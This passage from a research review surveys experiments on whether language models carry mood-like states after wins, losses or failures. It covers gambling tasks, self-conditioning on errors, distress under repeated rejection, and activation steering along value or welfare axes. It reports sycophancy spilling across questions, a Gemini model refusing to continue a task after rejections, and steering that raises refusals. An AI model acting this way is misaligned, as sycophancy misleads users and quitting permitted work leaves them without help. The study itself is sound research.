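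The happiness ratings would matter more if they predicted the next gamble, but Wang and colleagues did not test this. They fitted choices and happiness separately. Their formula for choices uses the amounts currently on offer and a fixed set of preferences, with no term for happiness or past results.

Their data would suit such a test well. Each gamble has stated odds and amounts, so the model can't learn anything about it from earlier results, and the trials come in random order. Adding the latest happiness rating to the choice formula would show whether the model gambles more when that rating is higher. Also adding recent outcomes and the points balance would help show whether the rating helps predict the model's choices beyond what those variables predict.

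### Reported feelings and choices

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) tested whether earlier ratings change later ones. Models rated how it would feel to win or lose amounts from £0.20 to £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. Two models did this in three ways: with each amount in a separate prompt, with their previous ratings in view, and with all the amounts in one prompt.

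The researchers described the strength of a rating as proportional to the amount raised to a power $\rho$. When $\rho$ is 1, a gain ten times as large gets a rating ten times as high.

| What the model could see | Fitted $\rho$ | Rating for £10 compared with £1 |
|---|---|---|
| One amount only | 0.16 to 0.20 | About 1.5 times |
| Its previous ratings | 0.34 to 0.56 | 2.2 to 3.6 times |
| All the amounts together | 0.87 to 0.98 | 7 to 10 times |

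The same £10 can therefore get a very different rating depending on what else is in the context. This is a problem for experiments that repeatedly ask the model to rate its happiness. A later rating may change because the model has more examples of how it has used the scale, rather than because of its winnings.

The ratings were also only weakly connected to the models' choices. Eight of nine instruction-trained models rated gains more strongly than equal losses when shown one amount at a time. If these ratings had guided their gambling, the models should have favoured gambles with equal gains and losses. But when choosing, they generally weighted losses about as heavily as gains, or slightly more.

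Marks and Vollberg then tried to explain each model's choices from its own ratings. In most conditions, the ratings explained the choices no better than the amounts of money did. The exception was Kimi K2.5 when it could see its previous ratings. Its ratings then explained its choices better than a money-based formula that treated all 30 runs alike, but no better than a formula fitted to each run separately, so the advantage may only reflect stable differences between runs.

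These ratings were about imagined outcomes, so they can't show how a model reacts to a real losing streak. But they make it risky to treat a model's reported feelings as a measure of what drives its choices. Dubedy reaches a similar view from GPT-4.1's emotion labels. In 302 rounds on the machine with a 35% win rate, the poor persona described itself as cautious while labelling its strategy risk seeking.

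### Copying human gamblers

Language models are trained on many accounts of gamblers who chase their losses, and may simply reproduce that behaviour. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) shows how readily models copy human choices described in a prompt. Yechiam and Tarabeih told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B about two currencies of equal value, the Tenit and the Tana, and said that people prefer 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas. Anyone would prefer the larger amount, so this preference doesn't suggest that people like Tenits more. The models still favoured Tenits in their own choices.

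The models also copied attitudes to losses described in the prompt. In another study, the prompt described an experiment in which people either avoided gambles with possible losses or accepted most of them. Qwen gave losses 1.74 times the weight of gains when the prompt described the cautious group, and about 0.93 times the weight when it described the bold group. Changing the number of participants in the described experiment from 43 to 10,583 made almost no difference.

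GPT-4o copied the behaviour even when warned that it was a bias. It normally gave losses 1.09 times the weight of gains, but this ratio rose to 1.79 after it read a summary of a paper reporting strong loss aversion. The increase is less surprising given that its instructions were to answer using only the information provided.

These experiments show that models copy behaviour described in the prompt, but not that every bias comes from copying the training text. Some results fit that idea poorly. Loss aversion is among the most famous findings about human choice, with people typically weighing losses about twice as heavily as gains, yet GPT-4o showed very little of it when the prompt gave it no behaviour to copy. The models Walsh and Barkett tested didn't reproduce the realization effect either, although that effect is less widely known.

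Lee and colleagues tested whether models copy betting patterns in their own game by adding a sample game to the prompt, in which the player bet either cautiously or more and more heavily. Across six combinations of commercial model and betting format, the escalating example clearly raised the bankruptcy rate only for Gemini when it chose its own bets, from 21% to 52%. Two of the other combinations had no bankruptcies with either example, so they were weak tests of copying.

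Loss chasing learned from stories about gamblers could still make a model take more risk after losing. Its origin matters mainly for predicting where else it would appear. A model continuing a familiar story should chase losses in a casino but not necessarily elsewhere. To test this, researchers could present the two matched slot-machine histories once as a casino game and once as a series of abstract choices for points, with the same odds and payouts. If recent losses made the model bet more only in the casino version, imitation would be the more likely explanation.

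## Whether failure or induced emotion in context changes other behaviour

The gambling experiments mostly measured how wins and losses affect the next bet in the same game. A mood would also affect unrelated tasks. Researchers have filled models' contexts with mistakes, rejections and emotional writing, and behaviour often changed a lot, but most of these changes have a simpler explanation than a mood.

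### Rival explanations

Suppose a conversation contains ten wrong sums, each followed by a complaint from the user. The model might copy earlier text, as with the frequency bias in the smallest Gemma model. It might infer that the sums are hard, or that the speaker whose lines it is continuing is bad at them. It might play a distressed character, since people who fail repeatedly in stories and online forums tend to sound upset. Or the failures might shift something that controls its behaviour in general, such as its caution or readiness to explore.

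| Explanation | Expected effect on an unrelated task | Change to the record that should remove the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Copying earlier text | None, unless the tasks share answers or a format | Hide the earlier answers but keep the complaints |
| Inferring that the task is hard | None | State how hard the task really is |
| Inferring that the speaker is unskilled | More mistakes, especially in similar subjects | Attribute the failures to someone else |
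| Playing a distressed character | Upset wording, and choices that suit an upset person | Remove everything that invites an emotional reply |
| General shift in control | More or less caution or exploration, even in calm prose | Remove the good or bad outcomes |

Several of these could operate at once. The last two are the hardest to separate, because a model might play a distressed character by computing something that works much like distress. Evidence for a general shift would at least have to come from a task that has nothing in common with the first.

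### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a very easy task. The prompt listed common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn the user named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

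A constant error rate could explain that. A model that gets each turn right with probability $p$ completes $t$ turns without a mistake with probability $p^t$, so at 95.5% accuracy per turn, about half the runs contain a mistake by turn 15. However, per-turn accuracy also fell as the task went on. This wasn't because one mistake made every later total wrong, since Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

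They then replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With no errors in the history, accuracy was still lower than at the start, which they attribute to the length of the context. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors increased, an effect they call self-conditioning. Context length had almost no effect on models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, but these models still became less accurate when the context contained errors.

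The user's messages contained only the next word, with no feedback that the models had failed. The models also could not have been repeating particular wrong numbers, because the total kept changing. They seem to have continued a pattern of unreliable answers, which fits the idea that a model infers from the context what kind of speaker to imitate. Sinha and colleagues similarly suggest a drift towards a personality that makes errors. If so, planted mistakes in arithmetic should also lower accuracy in other subjects, such as geography, but their study did not test this.

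The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models with reasoning mode switched on, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove it. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the reasoning models to produce the right answer instead of a likely continuation. They also suggest that earlier turns may have less influence because the models' context no longer includes their reasoning from those turns. The reasoning didn't refer to earlier answers. But an addition problem leaves little room for a mood to show, so reasoning might not remove the effect when a question has no single right answer.

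Sometimes an error persists because the model simply continues from it. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process a long list of records without reasoning and number each one. It made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval raised one number in the model's earlier output by 10, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When each later message began with the correct count, the model returned to that count within two steps in all 20 runs. Sinha and colleagues' measure would score the model's continuation from the wrong number as correct, because each number was one more than the last.

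Serval also found that a block of irrelevant text before every step made the count go wrong in all 20 runs. A record of failures can therefore change a model's performance simply by adding text. The proper comparison is with a record of similar length without failures.

Models also repeat wrong answers already in the conversation. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) asked a model the same question several times in one conversation, with a planted wrong answer after each earlier request and no comment from the user. This lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by an average of 36% on coding problems and 37% on spatial puzzles. Seven smaller models answered difficult science questions with four options each. After ten copies of a planted wrong answer, 75% to 99% of the models' own wrong answers matched it. Wrong answers picked at random would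 match it a third of the time.

Replies can also become less varied after good answers. Nam and colleagues asked models for 50 replies to each of a set of open-ended questions from real users. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 49 different replies per question on average, but only 8 when the context already contained five copies of one of its own replies. GPT-4.1's average fell only from 48 to 46. Copying can explain why good and bad answers had the same effect, but a reaction to failure can't.

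### A failed action and the news that it failed

When a model's call to a software tool fails, the program usually adds the call and the error message to the context and asks the model to continue. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured how this record affects the chance that the model will repeat the call. The six models tested were very small, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters.

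The failed call became more likely in all six. Among four candidate calls, its average probability rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 afterwards. To find out why, Gumaan tested another version in which the program acknowledged the call without revealing whether it had worked. The change in log-probability then splits into two parts:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{call}\mid\text{failed})}{P(\text{call}\mid\text{no attempt})} = \log\frac{P(\text{call}\mid\text{acknowledged})}{P(\text{call}\mid\text{no attempt})} + \log\frac{P(\text{call}\mid\text{failed})}{P(\text{call}\mid\text{acknowledged})}$$

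The first term on the right is the effect of having the call in the context, and the second is the added effect of learning that it failed. The first accounted for 83% of the total. An instruction not to repeat failed calls made no useful difference, but replacing the call with a short description of the failure removed 76% of the effect.

In a third version, the program reported that the same call had succeeded. This record differed from the failure record only in the reported outcome, which is the kind of comparison a study of mood needs. Across the six models, the log-probability of repeating the call was only about 0.8 higher after a failure message than after a success message, compared with 17.4 for the full effect of the failure record. Gumaan measured this only for the call that had failed, so failure messages could still have affected other behaviour.

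Later work on games complicates the main result. Gumaan made the failed calls by altering correct ones, and many were mistakes the model was unlikely to make itself. In *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026), a record of failure made a move more likely if the model had originally given it a probability below 1%, and less likely if that probability had been above 30%. An agent's own failures tend to be moves to which it gave a high probability, so in ordinary play the record should usually discourage repetition. This fits Gumaan's tests with freely acting agents, in which erasing the failed call and trying again produced 2.6 times as many exact repeats as leaving it in the context.

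The record of failure thus brings very different starting probabilities closer together. If one move starts 5 units of log-probability per token ahead of another, its lead shrinks to about 0.9 units once both have failed. This resembles a fall in $\beta$, which would make choices more random. But the measurement covers only the failed moves, and according to the paper, any change in the context would somewhat weaken the link with the original probabilities.

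Failure can also influence later decisions through notes that an agent writes for itself. In *Lessons from Luck* (2026), agents made a good decision that failed by chance and then had to choose a tool again. They chose the worse tool 0.4% of the time when their memory held an irrelevant note, and 11.6% of the time when it held a lesson that a model had written after a failure. For Qwen 3.8 Max, the rate with the lesson was 39.1%. The same lesson had almost no effect when the agents read it after a reported success.

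The standard instruction for writing such lessons may be one cause, though the study did not test this. The writer is told to explain why the attempt failed, and so may look for a fault where there was only bad luck. The effect in this experiment was on the choice of tool, so it is closer to option-specific learning than to a mood. A more general lesson, such as advice to avoid risks, could make bad luck in one task affect behaviour in others.

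### Distress under repeated rejection

Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, gave models unsolvable number puzzles and told them up to seven times that their answers were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 then picked out the most negative expression in each reply and scored it from 0 (no negative emotion) to 10 (extreme distress).

Gemma 3 27B's average distress score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. More than 70% of its eight-turn conversations contained strong distress (a score of 5 or more). Its replies went from apologies to statements that it was giving up, and some ended in incoherent strings of capitals and crying faces. Gemini models also showed distress, but their replies stayed coherent. Every model outside these two families had a strong distress rate below 1%.

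Soligo and colleagues changed the conversation in several ways to find the cause:

| Version of the puzzle conversation | Average distress score | Replies with strong distress |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompts such as "Continue" instead of rejections | Flat at about 1.7 | Almost none |
| Rejections, with the model's earlier replies hidden | Rises from 1.7 to 3.4 | About 14% by turn 5 |
| Rejections, with the whole conversation in a single message | Reaches 5.7 by turn 8 | 77% by turn 8 |

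The puzzles were just as impossible with neutral prompts, so being stuck on a task for many turns does not produce the distress by itself. Much of the increase came from the model seeing its own earlier replies and continuing in the same tone. But that can't explain why the score still doubled when those replies were hidden. Rejections are also more likely than "Continue" to lead to apologies, and a character who has to apologise seven times might sound more desperate each time.

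The differences between model families fit the idea that developers shape a model's character through training. Soligo and colleagues had models continue partly written replies and compared each model with its base version, which had learned only to predict text. The base versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo expressed similar amounts of distress. Later training increased it in Gemma and reduced it in the other two. When the partial reply was still neutral, the fully trained Gemma introduced strong distress in 6% of its continuations, compared with 2% for its base version and none for the trained Qwen and OLMo.

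The researchers also trained most of the distress away, using 280 pairs of replies to number puzzles to teach the model to prefer a calm reply over a distressed one. The share of replies with strong distress fell from 35% to 0.3%, including on kinds of question that were not in the training data, and scores on maths and reasoning tests did not fall. However, Gemma still often failed to recover when the researchers started it partway through an extremely distressed reply, with 38% of its continuations showing strong distress.

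Rejection clearly changes how Gemma writes, but there is little evidence that it changes anything else. Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes refused to continue the task, which is a change in behaviour as well as tone, but it was still responding to the same user about the same problem. Soligo and colleagues didn't follow the rejections with an unrelated task. The maths and reasoning tests compared Gemma with its retrained version, not a distressed model with a calm one.

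### Emotional text before a task

Other experimenters have put emotion into the context directly, without any failures. In *Inducing anxiety in large language models increases exploration and bias*, Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to write about 100 words on something that made it sad and anxious, something that made it happy and relaxed, or, as a neutral condition, a fact it knew. They then placed this text before a different task. On an anxiety questionnaire scored from 1 to 4, GPT-3.5 averaged 2.53 after the anxious text, 2.03 after the neutral text and 1.77 after the happy text. It also gave more biased answers to questions about groups of people after anxious text than after happy text.

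The first version of the paper includes a bandit experiment with two arms and ten turns. The title of a later version, *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias*, no longer mentions exploration. To describe the choices, Coda-Forno and colleagues used the formula

$$P(\text{choose arm 1}) = \Phi\!\left(w_1 V + w_2 \frac{V}{TU} + w_3 RU\right)$$

where $V$ is how much better arm 1 seems than arm 2, $TU$ is the total uncertainty about both arms, $RU$ is how much more uncertain arm 1 is, and $\Phi$ turns the result into a probability. They interpret the three weights as exploitation, random exploration and directed exploration. Compared with anxious text, happy text raised the first weight by 0.69 and lowered the other two by 0.99 and 0.11. They conclude that anxiety made GPT-3.5 explore more.

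The evidence that anxious text increases exploration is weak. The comparison was between anxious and happy text, so the happy text might have reduced exploration without the anxious text having any effect. The first two terms both multiply $V$, so a rise in one weight and a fall in the other partly cancel. Only the third weight clearly measures attraction to the uncertain arm, and its change was small (p = 0.02). Each condition used just three texts, so one odd text could have had a large influence. The paper also reports no significant difference in rewards between anxious and neutral text, but the p-value it gives, 0.003, contradicts this.

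Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a more thorough test in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* They used the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player makes 100 choices among four decks. Two decks pay $100 a draw but have penalties so large that they lose money overall. The other two pay $50 a draw and make money overall. Each model first wrote a scene meant to evoke happiness, sadness, anger or anxiety without naming the emotion, and the scene stayed in its context during the game.

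The main experiments tested four models, with 4 to 20 billion parameters, in three agent designs. The first agent saw a list of past results, the second also wrote brief reasoning, and the third kept and revised a short written strategy. Ho and colleagues ran each condition 18 times, using the same payoff schedules with and without the emotion. On average, emotion had no significant effect on how often the agents chose the good decks.

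Anger affected some combinations of model and agent. With the list of results, it reduced the number of decks that two Qwen models tried in the first ten rounds by about 0.85 standard deviations. It increased the number in GPT-oss-20b and Llama 3.1 8B, by 0.33 and 0.56 standard deviations. Anger also made one of the Qwen models settle on a deck about 11 rounds earlier. That result is probably not due to chance, because its p-value of 0.0003 would remain significant after correcting for the 12 combinations. But these changes didn't consistently lead to better or worse choices later.

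Ho and colleagues also report that anger made agents less sensitive to penalties. They base this on agents that had a written strategy and mostly chose bad decks in the first 20 rounds. Over the next 20, angry agents were slower than neutral ones to switch to the good decks. The pattern was significant only in GPT-oss-20b, which tended to turn its early results into firm rules. Anger may therefore have made the model stick to its rules rather than changed how much weight it gave to penalties.

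Anger increased exploration in one model and reduced it in another. This is easier to understand if each model plays an angry gambler in its own way than if anger works like a general mood. The experiments also can't rule out that the models have different internal mechanisms.

### When rewards change the weights

These effects all depend on text that the model can still read, but training can have effects that remain after the text is gone. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, tested one such effect with a design from animal research. In a 1967 experiment, pairs of dogs received identical electric shocks, but only one dog in each pair could end them by pressing a panel. Most of the dogs whose panel did nothing later failed to learn to escape shocks in a new box. Psychologists called this learned helplessness.

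Schulz used pairs of identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B. Each copy played a game in which it answered A or B twice. One copy usually earned a reward for answering B and then A, and rarely otherwise. Its partner received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. After 64 training updates, Schulz cleared the prompt and trained both copies on a version of the game with new symbols. In all eight pairs, the copy whose rewards had depended on its answers learned faster, and it gained an average of 4.0 percentage points more than its partner during the new training.

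Copies that had received no rewards learned about as fast as the partners without control, so the advantage came mostly from having control, and there was little sign of helplessness. But the copies with control had also practised differently, because they soon gave the rewarded answer almost every time.

In a second experiment, Schulz fixed the answers in advance, so both copies trained on the same answers and received the same number of rewards. In one copy the rewards always followed B and then A, while in the other they followed answers at random. The first copy again learned a new task faster in all 16 pairs, by 8.7 points. This task had three options, three answers in a row and a new format, so the copies could not reuse the old sequence.

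Both copies in a pair received equal reward, so a lasting good mood from winning more often can't explain the difference. The explanation might not require anything like a sense of control either. Rewards that follow a rule push the weights in a consistent direction, while random rewards push them back and forth, and Schulz leaves open whether a consistent push is enough to produce the difference. The advantage was also in the speed of further training, which is different from a change in caution or exploration during a conversation.

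Results from training may not apply to in-context effects. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) describes experiments that gave models a trait through prompts, examples or training, then measured changes in unrelated traits. The changes caused by reinforcement learning correlated at only 0.42 with those caused by supervised fine-tuning, even though both methods change the weights.

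### Tests with an unrelated second task

None of these experiments on context could show cross-task spillover, because none combined news of success or failure with an unrelated second task:

| Experiment | In the context | Measured next | Told of success or failure? | Unrelated task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues | Wrong totals | The next total | No | No |
| Nam and colleagues | Wrong answers | The same question | No | No |
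| Gumaan | A failed call | The same call | Yes | No |
| Soligo and colleagues | Rejected answers | The next attempt | Yes | No |
| Coda-Forno and colleagues | Emotional text | A questionnaire, a bandit task and bias questions | No | Yes |
| Ho and colleagues | An imagined scene | A card game | No | Yes |

*Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) measures whether a model's behaviour on one question carries over to a different question in the same conversation. Refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) carried over strongly, and invented facts much less. In Llama 3.1, the effect remained when the researchers kept the final question the same and varied only what the model had done just before it.

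This spillover of behaviour involves no wins or losses, but it is a problem for studies of mood. A model that wrote cautiously after a losing streak might stay cautious on the next question merely because its earlier answers were cautious. An experimenter could avoid this by writing the model's earlier turns in advance and using the same ones after wins and losses.

No published experiment appears to have given a model matched records of wins and losses and then tested it on something unrelated. In a good experiment, the two records would describe the same choices in the same calm wording and differ only in their results. The prompt would explain that a coin toss had decided each result, so losses would not be evidence of a hard task or an unskilled player. The model would then answer an unrelated question with a safe and a risky option, such as whether to book a tight flight connection.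 A third record of the same length, with no results, would show whether wins, losses or both had changed the answer.

If losses made the model choose the safer flight, neither copying nor a sensible inference from the record would easily explain it. The model might still be playing a discouraged character, which could be difficult to rule out from its answers alone.

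## What activations record about success and failure

A model's answers may not be enough to distinguish a lasting internal state from a convincing imitation of one. Researchers can also study the activations behind the answers and change them to see how behaviour responds. Changing them matters because, as with recurrent agents' internal states, a quantity can be read from a network's activations without influencing what the network does.

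Option-specific learning needs only a local signal of whether a single result was better or worse than expected. A change in behaviour across the whole task, or in other tasks, would need a general signal of how well things are going, and that signal would have to persist after the result that caused it.

### Prediction errors in Llama

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024), Demircan, Saanum and colleagues looked for a local signal in Llama 3 70B. In their main task, the model chose Left or Right to enter one of two states, Apple or Orange, but received no reward. It then chose Left or Right again and received a reward. To do well, it had to value the first choice by what that choice led to.

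The temporal difference error extends the reward prediction error to tasks like this:

$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_a Q(s', a) - Q(s, a)$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the state the choice led to, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Suppose the learner values going Left at 0.5, receives no immediate reward, and arrives in a state whose best option it values at 1. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4, which is positive even though the learner hasn't earned any reward yet.

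Llama often found the best route within 30 attempts, but a version with 8 billion parameters did no better than chance. A learner driven by these errors predicted Llama's choices better than one that considered only immediate rewards. A rule that repeated frequent actions predicted Llama's choices worse than chance, so simple copying doesn't explain the result.

Llama represents each token with 8,192 numbers, and a single concept may be spread over many of them. Demircan and colleagues therefore trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite these numbers as a combination of a few active features. One feature's activity, in layer 34 of 80, correlated at 0.58 with the temporal difference error, so the two shared about a third of their variation. They picked this feature as the best match among a great many, so luck probably inflated the correlation somewhat.

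The interventions are stronger evidence. When the researchers set this feature to zero before each choice, Llama earned less and behaved less like the error-driven learner. Forcing the feature to a large negative value made later layers match values and errors less closely. Switching off the feature with the lowest correlation did not make Llama's choices less like the learner's. That control could have been stricter, because a feature unrelated to the task may hardly have been active.

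In a second task, Llama predicted the moves of 50 other learners as they found their way around a grid. Some features had a correlation of at least 0.75 with those learners' errors, and switching off four of them made Llama's predictions worse. A third task had no rewards. Llama read the names of places visited on a random walk, and some features matched errors in predicting which places would come next. These features can therefore record another agent's errors, or a surprise that is neither good nor bad.

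Eldar and colleagues propose that mood summarises recent prediction errors. If so, a model that computes such errors has the information it needs to form a mood. Demircan and colleagues looked for these errors and for the values of particular actions, and found mechanisms for learning about individual options. They did not look for a running average across options.

### Attention as a learning rule

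Attention could also use rewards without computing a prediction error, by giving past outputs more influence when their scores are high. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) prove in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* that it can. Their context contains several replies to the same request, each with a score. With suitable weights, attention combines the replies in a way that resembles REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that makes past actions more likely in proportion to the reward they earned. In simplified form, the activations shift towards

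$$\sum_i w_i v_i, \qquad w_i \propto r_i \quad \text{or} \quad w_i \propto e^{r_i}$$

where $v_i$ represents reply $i$ and $r_i$ is its score. The first choice of $w_i$ corresponds to linear attention, a simplified form that is easier to analyse, and the second to the softmax attention that real models use.

If a generous scorer raised every score by the same amount, the relative weights would become more equal under the linear rule but stay the same under the softmax rule. For example, if two replies score 1 and 2, the better one gets 2 times the weight of the other under the linear rule and 2.7 times under the softmax rule. If both scores are 10 points higher, the ratio falls to 1.09 under the linear rule and stays at 2.7 under the softmax rule. The added points cancel out in the softmax, as they do when an equal amount is added to every arm in the standard choice rule.

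Like the earlier proof that transformers can approximate LinUCB, this is a construction, not a finding about trained models. Its match with REINFORCE is exact only under simplifying conditions. Kaneko and Baldwin also tested several language models and found a strong correlation between attention weights and scores. The construction predicts this correlation, but a model might attend more to good replies for other reasons.

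### The value axis

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, searched Qwen3-8B for a general signal of whether the model's current approach will succeed. They began with a guessing game. A player rewrites a paragraph to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives only +1 or −1. The player gets up to five attempts before moving on to a new paragraph with the same rule. The player discovers the rule between the second and sixth paragraphs and from then on succeeds at the first attempt.

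To control when the discovery happened, Jiang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 of these games in Qwen's style. They then recorded Qwen's activations on the first paragraph after the discovery, and split it at the point where the text satisfied the rule. The value axis is the average difference between the two parts:

$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}}\left(\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{after}}^{\,c} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{before}}^{\,c}\right)$$

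where $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of games and each $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is the average activation over the tokens in one part. If the player writes "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it", the axis contrasts the words after the dash with those before it. Any other text $s$ then gets the score

$$\text{val}(s) = \frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{t \in s}\cos(\mathbf{h}_t, \mathbf{v})$$

The cosine is 1 when two directions are the same, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite.

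Both parts of the paragraph follow the same record of +1s and −1s, so the axis contrasts text written after reaching the goal with text written just before, not a winning history with a losing one. The text written after reaching the goal also always comes later in the paragraph, so position may have contributed to the axis. If so, position would help the axis on the 25 new rules that Jiang and colleagues used as a check, where it separated the two parts almost perfectly, but not on other kinds of task.

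One of those tasks was a set of 455 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. After Qwen wrote a solution, the researchers asked whether it was correct. The score was higher on "yes" than on "no", and the pattern reversed when they asked whether the solution was incorrect, so the axis was responding to more than the word "yes". Solutions in which Qwen changed course, with words such as "Wait" or "Actually", had lower scores on average, and the score dropped sharply just before the change.

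The results for code are harder to interpret. Jiang and colleagues compared correct solutions to 225 programming problems with damaged versions. Correct code usually scored higher, by 1.05 standard deviations when they had shuffled the lines and by 0.69 when they had replaced every variable name with a single letter. Logical bugs made less difference, even though they break a program and renaming variables doesn't. The axis may partly record how orderly the code looks.

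Steering Qwen's activations towards the high-value end of the axis made it more likely to say that a partial solution would turn out correct, and less likely to backtrack. Steering towards low value had the opposite effects. In programming, high value led to shorter solutions with fewer comments, and low value to longer ones with rambling explanations. Backtracking is a kind of exploration, since the model abandons one approach to try another. If a run of failures lowered this signal and it stayed low, it could shift the model's behaviour across the whole task.

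Jiang and colleagues did find a spillover, but they produced it by changing the model's weights. They trained 50 copies of Qwen to prefer a particular word, such as "grapefruit", using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one reply in a pair over the other. The preferred word then had the highest value score among the options in 36% of trials, up from 21%. When 20 of the copies had to use their preferred word in variable names, they wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, as they did under high-value steering. Copies trained to avoid a word wrote longer programs with more comments when they had to use it.

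A word with a good history in training can therefore change how a model handles unrelated tasks. It is less clear whether success makes the model more confident in general. After Qwen was trained on the answers to one school mathematics benchmark, its value scores rose on new questions from that benchmark but not on a different mathematics test. The researchers did not test whether a series of −1s lowers the score on the next, unrelated request.

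### The emoji maze

In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) rewarded models and then looked for what had changed inside them. They wanted rewards that had no connection with words such as "good" or "failure", so they built a maze out of emoji. A model read which emoji lay in each direction and answered with a compass point. One emoji brought a large reward, another a penalty, and a third a very small penalty for each step. The researchers call these emoji Gold, Mold and Path, but the models never saw those names.

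After training, Han and colleagues averaged the activations on routes ending at each emoji and computed

$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{Gold}} = \bar{\mathbf{a}}_{\text{Gold}} - \bar{\mathbf{a}}_{\text{others}}, \qquad \mathbf{v}_{\text{Mold}} = \bar{\mathbf{a}}_{\text{Mold}} - \bar{\mathbf{a}}_{\text{others}}$$

The two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions, as if reward and punishment were the two ends of one axis.

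Part of this opposition could come from the subtraction itself, because Gold's average is part of what the researchers subtract from Mold's, and vice versa. If the three outcomes produced equally strong but unrelated activations, and each subtraction weighted the other two outcomes equally, the cosine would be −0.5 even with no shared axis. Han and colleagues checked for this by subtracting only the Path activations from both Gold's and Mold's. Unrelated activations would then give a cosine of +0.5, but the vectors still pointed in opposite directions.

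A replication by the developer davidafrica, *functional-wellbeing*, adds evidence that the axis appears with learning. Qwen3-4B had a cosine of −0.54, weaker than the original study's figure of about −0.85. The larger Qwen3-14B showed no opposition early in training (+0.15) but later reached −0.86. Llama 3.1 8B, which did not master the maze, ended at +0.09. These are single runs, so they are only suggestive.

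Outside the maze, adding the punishment vector to a model's activations made it describe its own state more negatively, doubt its answers, refuse more requests and backtrack so much that it sometimes got stuck correcting itself. Adding the reward vector had the opposite effects. The model's activations along these vectors also differed between right and wrong answers on mathematics and general-knowledge tests, even when its confidence was similar.

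Most of these effects were the same when Han and colleagues added the vectors to a model that hadn't been trained in the maze, and they also appeared in models that had only learned to predict text. The researchers conclude that maze training made use of a representation the model already had of how well things are going relative to its goals. They call this representation a functional welfare axis and don't claim that the model experiences anything.

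The results held when the researchers swapped which emoji earned the reward, so they don't reflect hidden associations with one emoji. They also held across model families, sizes and reinforcement learning algorithms. They largely persisted when the researchers replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of what to do and gives no rewards. The axis may therefore have more to do with reaching a goal than with reward itself.

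This evidence bears only indirectly on learning in context, because the maze rewards changed the weights and never appeared in the prompt. The vectors therefore don't show what a frozen model computes after reading a record of its own successes. A closer test used school mathematics problems. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026), a philosophical review of this and two similar studies, reports that the researchers told the model "That's right" or "That's wrong" and measured its position on the axis immediately afterwards. Telling the model it has succeeded can evidently move the signal at that moment. But the change would count as a mood only if it lasted into the next problem, and the words "right" and "wrong" might themselves account for it.

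Steering is also limited as evidence because experimenters choose how far to move the activations, and an ordinary losing streak may move them much less. For example, if ten losses moved them by 1% of their usual size but backtracking rose only with a 10% shift, the losses would not increase backtracking through this axis, even though steering could. A model may also not rely on a direction that can change its behaviour. According to Williams, *Probing persona-dependent preferences in language models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) found that adding one direction could change which of two tasks Gemma 3 27B preferred, but removing it left the model's ordinary choices almost unchanged.

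### States stored in the cache

Even a strong signal could affect a later task only if something preserved it. In a transformer, the key-value cache could do this. It stores the keys and values computed for earlier tokens in a conversation, so that the model doesn't have to compute them again. A state that was active while the model read about a loss could leave a trace in the cache, which every new token draws on through attention.

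In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) tested whether such traces affect choices. They made a valence direction by comparing activations on short passages about positive states, such as contentment and relief, with activations on passages about negative ones, such as dread and frustration. The model then "visited" two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times each, and wrote a few sentences on each visit. At the end, it chose one zone to continue in.

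In the most informative version, the model wrote all its descriptions without steering. Berg and Kaiser then had it process the finished text again, adding the valence direction only during the visits to one zone. They switched the steering off before the choice and measured

$$\Delta m = m_{\text{steered}} - m_{\text{unsteered}}, \qquad m = \log\frac{p(\text{steered zone})}{p(\text{other zone})}$$

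For example, if the steering moved the model from an even choice to a 60% preference for the steered zone, $\Delta m$ would be 0.41. The words were the same in both cases, so any difference had to come from the cache.

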